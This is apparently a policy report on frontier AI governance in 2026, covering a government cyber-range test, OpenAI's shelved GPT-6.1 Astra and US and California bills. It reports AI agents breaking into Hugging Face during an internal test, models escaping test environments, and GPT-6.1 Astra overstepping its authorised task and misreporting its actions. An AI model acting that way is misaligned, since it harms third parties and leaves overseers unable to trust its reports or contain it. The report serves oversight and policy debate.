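
Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A US security firm, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no passwords. The institute told it to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research systems, and gave it no other guidance.

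| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No successful run |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No successful run |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which also describes how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

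The test favoured the attackers in several ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated security software ran on the network, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. The testers also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. Compared with the simulated network, most real companies use cloud services and have many more users and old systems, which could make an attack easier or harder.

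These conditions limit what can be inferred from the result about real companies, but they don't explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. Sol was still OpenAI's strongest public model in August. The test may understate what an attacker could do, because the institute did not measure how much the models could help a skilled person, and it thought human guidance or a larger budget might improve the results.

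AISI concluded that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help, and that AI's cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. The advice was useful, but GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for almost three months. The safeguards were off during the test, so it confirmed how dangerous the model could be but not whether OpenAI had been right to release it.

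### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to The News International (2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done (summarised in Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

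Both problems concern how the model behaved, while capability thresholds measure what a model can do, so a law that applied only when a model crossed a new threshold might not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a commercially important release, at least when an earlier model is already on sale and a replacement may be close. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

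Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. The company mainly wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay.

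Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues while pretraining is paused. Researchers can still run smaller experiments and improve existing models, so the pause may delay progress by much less than its full length. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. The group's forecasts have wide ranges, and its members also favour a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown, so they were unlikely to consider six weeks significant.

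Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expected this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and got a delay of 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

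Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's commercial lead but hardly change when dangerous models arrive. The forecast also leaves out the benefit Anthropic wanted, a model that is harder to steal and better behaved. To judge whether the delay achieved that, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic had set and whether the model met it before training began.

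### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) says they had warned the US government privately before going public. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

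The order in which they disclosed this makes sense, because publishing the methods at once would have helped attackers and telling nobody would have left governments using weakened protection. But warning Washington privately lets US officials decide which other governments hear about the danger, and when. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the United States and confirmed that it was valid.

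None of the frontier-model rules clearly required the warning. The discovery had not caused the kind of harm that generally triggers the incident rules in SB 53 and the EU code, and the companies had not released the models. In June, Anthropic had promised the Commerce Department early access to models that advanced abilities relevant to national security, and that promise may have covered this case. OpenAI had made no such public promise. Rules about releasing models are also poorly suited to this danger, because a method for breaking encryption can be written down and stolen even if the model that found it never leaves the company.

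### Whether the restraint was enough

These decisions are good evidence that competition does not always force developers to release whatever they build. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic delayed a training run during a close race. The companies also acted faster than a legislature could have, on problems that existing laws barely covered.

It is harder to say how voluntary the restraint was. Four days before OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, 15 attorneys general had sent a letter demanding that it stop dangerous hacking tests until it could control them. The Commission had just gained the power to recall models, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the break-in and Astra's test results, and it had begun pausing work before the letter arrived. But both companies knew that governments might step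 in if they did not act.

The restraint also depended on companies continuing to choose it. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause from its main safety policy in February, so no published commitment required its delay in November, and the delay did not commit it to do the same for the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. A law would matter most when Anthropic does not, and for developers that never slow down voluntarily.

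In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented his company's self-restraint as a first step towards legislation, not a substitute for it. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases and training runs. Lifland thinks Amodei's plans are too weak but agrees that the government should have this power. He expected officials to face disputed judgements about risk, but preferred this to "trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits" of their own work.

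For GPT-6.1 Astra, a duty to disclose would have been more useful than a power to block release, since OpenAI withheld the model anyway. Under SB 53, OpenAI had to publish a summary of its risk assessments for GPT-6 Astra, but not for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered too unreliable to sell. California might learn of risks from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra through a confidential summary, up to three months later. Other developers could have used that summary to check their own models for the same faults, but they had no right to see it.

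## September to December 2026: proposals for binding limits

In autumn 2026, politicians in California and Washington, D.C. worked on rules that would let a government, instead of the developer, decide how safe a frontier model has to be. By early December, California had enacted two laws on AI auditing, and its governor had published recommendations for a much stricter version of SB 53. Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, but none had passed.

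### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

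A duty like this would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. It would also have covered Astra, the model OpenAI later rated Critical, during training. But monitoring a model does not determine whether its developer may release it.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems, told Fortune that the new requirements could become a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring technology, which would slow them down. OpenAI said its aim was to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". A year earlier, it had told Governor Newsom in a letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

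OpenAI would gain an advantage from such a rule because it had already begun paying for this kind of monitoring. California could limit the harm to smaller rivals by applying the duty only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, but a small company with a dangerous model would then be exempt. Kimura himself accepted that the rules could be necessary and also protect OpenAI from competition.

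### What California has enacted

In a September executive order, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also asked them how companies and the state could ensure that a dangerous model can be shut down before it does more harm. He directed state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

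AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, explains how the bill worked at that stage. A seven-member commission would include two people from AI businesses, an academic expert on AI safety, and the Attorney General or a delegate. It would write two kinds of standard:

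- A minimum compliance standard, for checking whether a system meets the requirements of existing California law.
- An advanced safety standard, for checking whether a system goes substantially beyond those requirements and follows the best current practice.

To become an independent verification organisation, an auditor would have to show that it could make the more demanding of these assessments. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresented their findings or had conflicts of interest.

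The July version of SB 813 did not require any developer to hire an auditor, nor did it make a company liable just for failing to meet one of the commission's standards. The bill would therefore have done little about the Hugging Face break-in unless OpenAI had invited an auditor to examine its test environment. The same is true of AB 1405, which regulates auditors rather than models.

The two laws are more useful as preparation for compulsory audits. A register and common standards could help the small auditing industry grow, and any later law requiring audits could rely on them.

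| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Law, signed by 18 November | State agencies have orders to speed up the work |
| SB 813 | Law, signed by 18 November | Commission due by 1 July 2027 under the July version; state agencies have orders to speed up the work |
| Recommendations of 18 November | Proposal | The Legislature would have to pass a bill |

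### The report of 18 November

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. The agency had consulted the expert group and Cal OES, the emergency office that had decided the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

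The table sets out the main recommendations, as the governor's office summarised them, beside the current law.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does now | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies | Large developers write their own safety frameworks and must follow them | A company could no longer lower its legal obligations by rewriting its framework |
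| Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but do not have to use any | Outside testing would become compulsory and would start before release |
| Wider reporting of safety incidents | Developers report most incidents only if they cause injury or catastrophic harm | The state would hear about more incidents |
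| Verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation | The state could act against the model itself |
| A power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input | Large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | The state could limit how far developers automate AI research |

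The baseline standards would be the biggest change, because a state standard could prohibit a release that a company's own framework allowed. The standards could also apply to small developers, which would partly answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047. But if they covered every AI company, they would have to be much lighter for a start-up with a harmless product than for OpenAI, or Kimura's objection would become much stronger.

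The governor's office justified the recommendations partly by citing "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The wider reporting rules would therefore presumably cover the Hugging Face break-in. Compulsory checks during development might have revealed that OpenAI had not isolated its test properly.

The shutdown power would probably have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not publicly identify its agents as the attackers until nine days after the attack ended. A state cannot order a company to stop a model if neither knows what the model is doing, so the power would be much more useful alongside the monitoring that OpenAI had asked for in August.

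The standards and outside tests would matter more than the shutdown order for a model rated Critical. California could have required OpenAI to show before launch that Astra's safeguards worked. It would have been harder for the state to call the launch an emergency, because OpenAI had added safeguards and no attack was under way.

A legal cap on recursive self-improvement would let the state keep a limit in place even if a company withdrew its own, as Anthropic did in February with its lower threshold for automated AI research.

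California could not apply any of this quickly. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs it, so a bill signed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028, though it could apply immediately if two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

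Some experts, including Ziosi, wanted California to strengthen SB 53 but keep its "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Ziosi said the state needed stronger outside evaluation and a response to recursive self-improvement. The November recommendations would address both, but with much more direct state control.

### Congress moves away from overriding the states

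In June 2026 the main federal proposal was the Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

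Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it with four other members on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would have let the government suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. That week other House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

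In September, Senate negotiators were still planning to override state AI laws. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition also asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

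By December, the three leading proposals would no longer override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim, Irwin and Ford called "a remarkable shift" in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the proposals, based mainly on that article.

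| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Summary published on 19 November | Introduced on 3 December | Outline published on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft |
| Approval before release | No general requirement, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
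| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | No special rules reported | No special rules reported | Developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | None reported | None reported | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
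| Republican sponsors | None | None | One, Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act applies most closely to the Hugging Face break-in. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. OpenAI could argue that running an agent in a safety test is not deploying it, but it would find the liability rule harder to avoid. The agents attacked another company without anyone at OpenAI intending it, which is close to the situation the rule describes.

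MONITOR's approval requirement would not have prevented the break-in, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It would have mattered much more for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched two days after saying the model had reached Critical. Under MONITOR, OpenAI would have needed permission first. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing approach into a formal licensing system. Unlike that approach, the system would be based on a law that Congress had debated.

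FRONTIER would also let the government stop a model like Astra, but the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less about what they had to achieve. The bill might have done more about the break-in. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, the bill's June draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. If the revised version keeps that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. Unlike SB 53, the June draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

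Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with how fast developers advance. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The power would go well beyond Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay.

The 18-month wait is a serious weakness. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of its new session, 3 January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028. The wait is longer than the time between Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 and OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical, which was just over 15 months. Officials could use the emergency power sooner, but the regular system of standards and evaluations would not yet be running.

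### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Democrats lead all three proposals, so their majorities should make committee hearings and votes easier to get. But bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any that pass.

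Republican support will therefore matter. Maloy's backing gives the SAFE AI Act some, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as wanting "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined her revised bill. Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework of six principles, described in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

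Developers are trying to influence the result. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wanted outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If Hashim is right, Anthropic sought less from legislators than Amodei had proposed in public.

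The White House may bring in outside checks before Congress does. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Such a deadline can take effect much faster than a new law, but a president can drop it without Congress's approval.

### China's pledge

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover internal tests like OpenAI's as well as the release of a model with Critical abilities, but the pledge is too general to show whether they would or when any duty would begin. A Chinese law could be particularly important for the country's leading open models, which the White House's review framework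 exempts.

### Cost and innovation

The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act worried that oversight could hold back American companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they wanted uniform national standards, with duties based on a developer's size, to avoid differing state rules. Under the newer proposals, standards would no longer be uniform, and a developer could face federal evaluators as well as auditors in Illinois and a standards commission in California.

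Legislators could reduce this cost without removing state powers, for example by letting one audit satisfy several regulators, much as SB 53 already allows for incident reports. The lack of clear rules also hurts companies. With a published standard, Anthropic could have known what it had to fix before it launched Fable 5.

### Whether governments can judge the models

A legal power to approve models is worth little if the regulator cannot evaluate them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, wrote in June about an earlier blueprint for federal oversight that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI's annual budget was $15 million. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

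Money would not solve the whole problem, because the science of testing is immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. It favours licensing private verifiers to attract investment and talent to a field that now depends on a few small groups such as METR. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, made a similar case in remarks published by Capitol Releases. He called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules.

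Competition could also make verifiers lenient if developers choose and pay them. Anthropic's June proposals included some protection against this. An evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report, and could publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. These terms would have given the METR investigators more freedom than they had at OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there were only about five frontier developers.

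The immature science is a better argument against a precise legal threshold than against all binding rules. A regulator can require that a hacking test have no route to the internet, or that someone watch the agents while it runs, without measuring exactly how dangerous the model is. In July 2026, either rule would have been more useful than a perfect definition of the Critical threshold.

### Constitutional limits

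The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it would probably look more closely at the Great American AI Act's implications for free expression. US courts have often allowed laws that make businesses disclose facts about their products, so a requirement to publish test results would probably survive a legal challenge. A company would have a stronger objection to being made to publish an opinion it disputed, such as a regulator's view of how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe.

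In an emergency shutdown, the government could take away a product used by millions of people before its developer had a chance to respond. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and an emergency power limited to "serious and immediate danger". Anthropic received neither written reasons nor a prompt hearing with the directive against Fable 5. The law would need to require both after any order for the promised due process to be meaningful.

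California also faces the objection that a state may not regulate the whole country's AI industry. The US Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states, and a California shutdown order could cut off users everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states, so an effect outside California is not enough to invalidate a law. Safety standards for models sold or developed in California would be easier to defend in court than an order to shut down a model everywhere. Congress could remove much of the doubt by explicitly allowing states to set stricter rules, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act intend.
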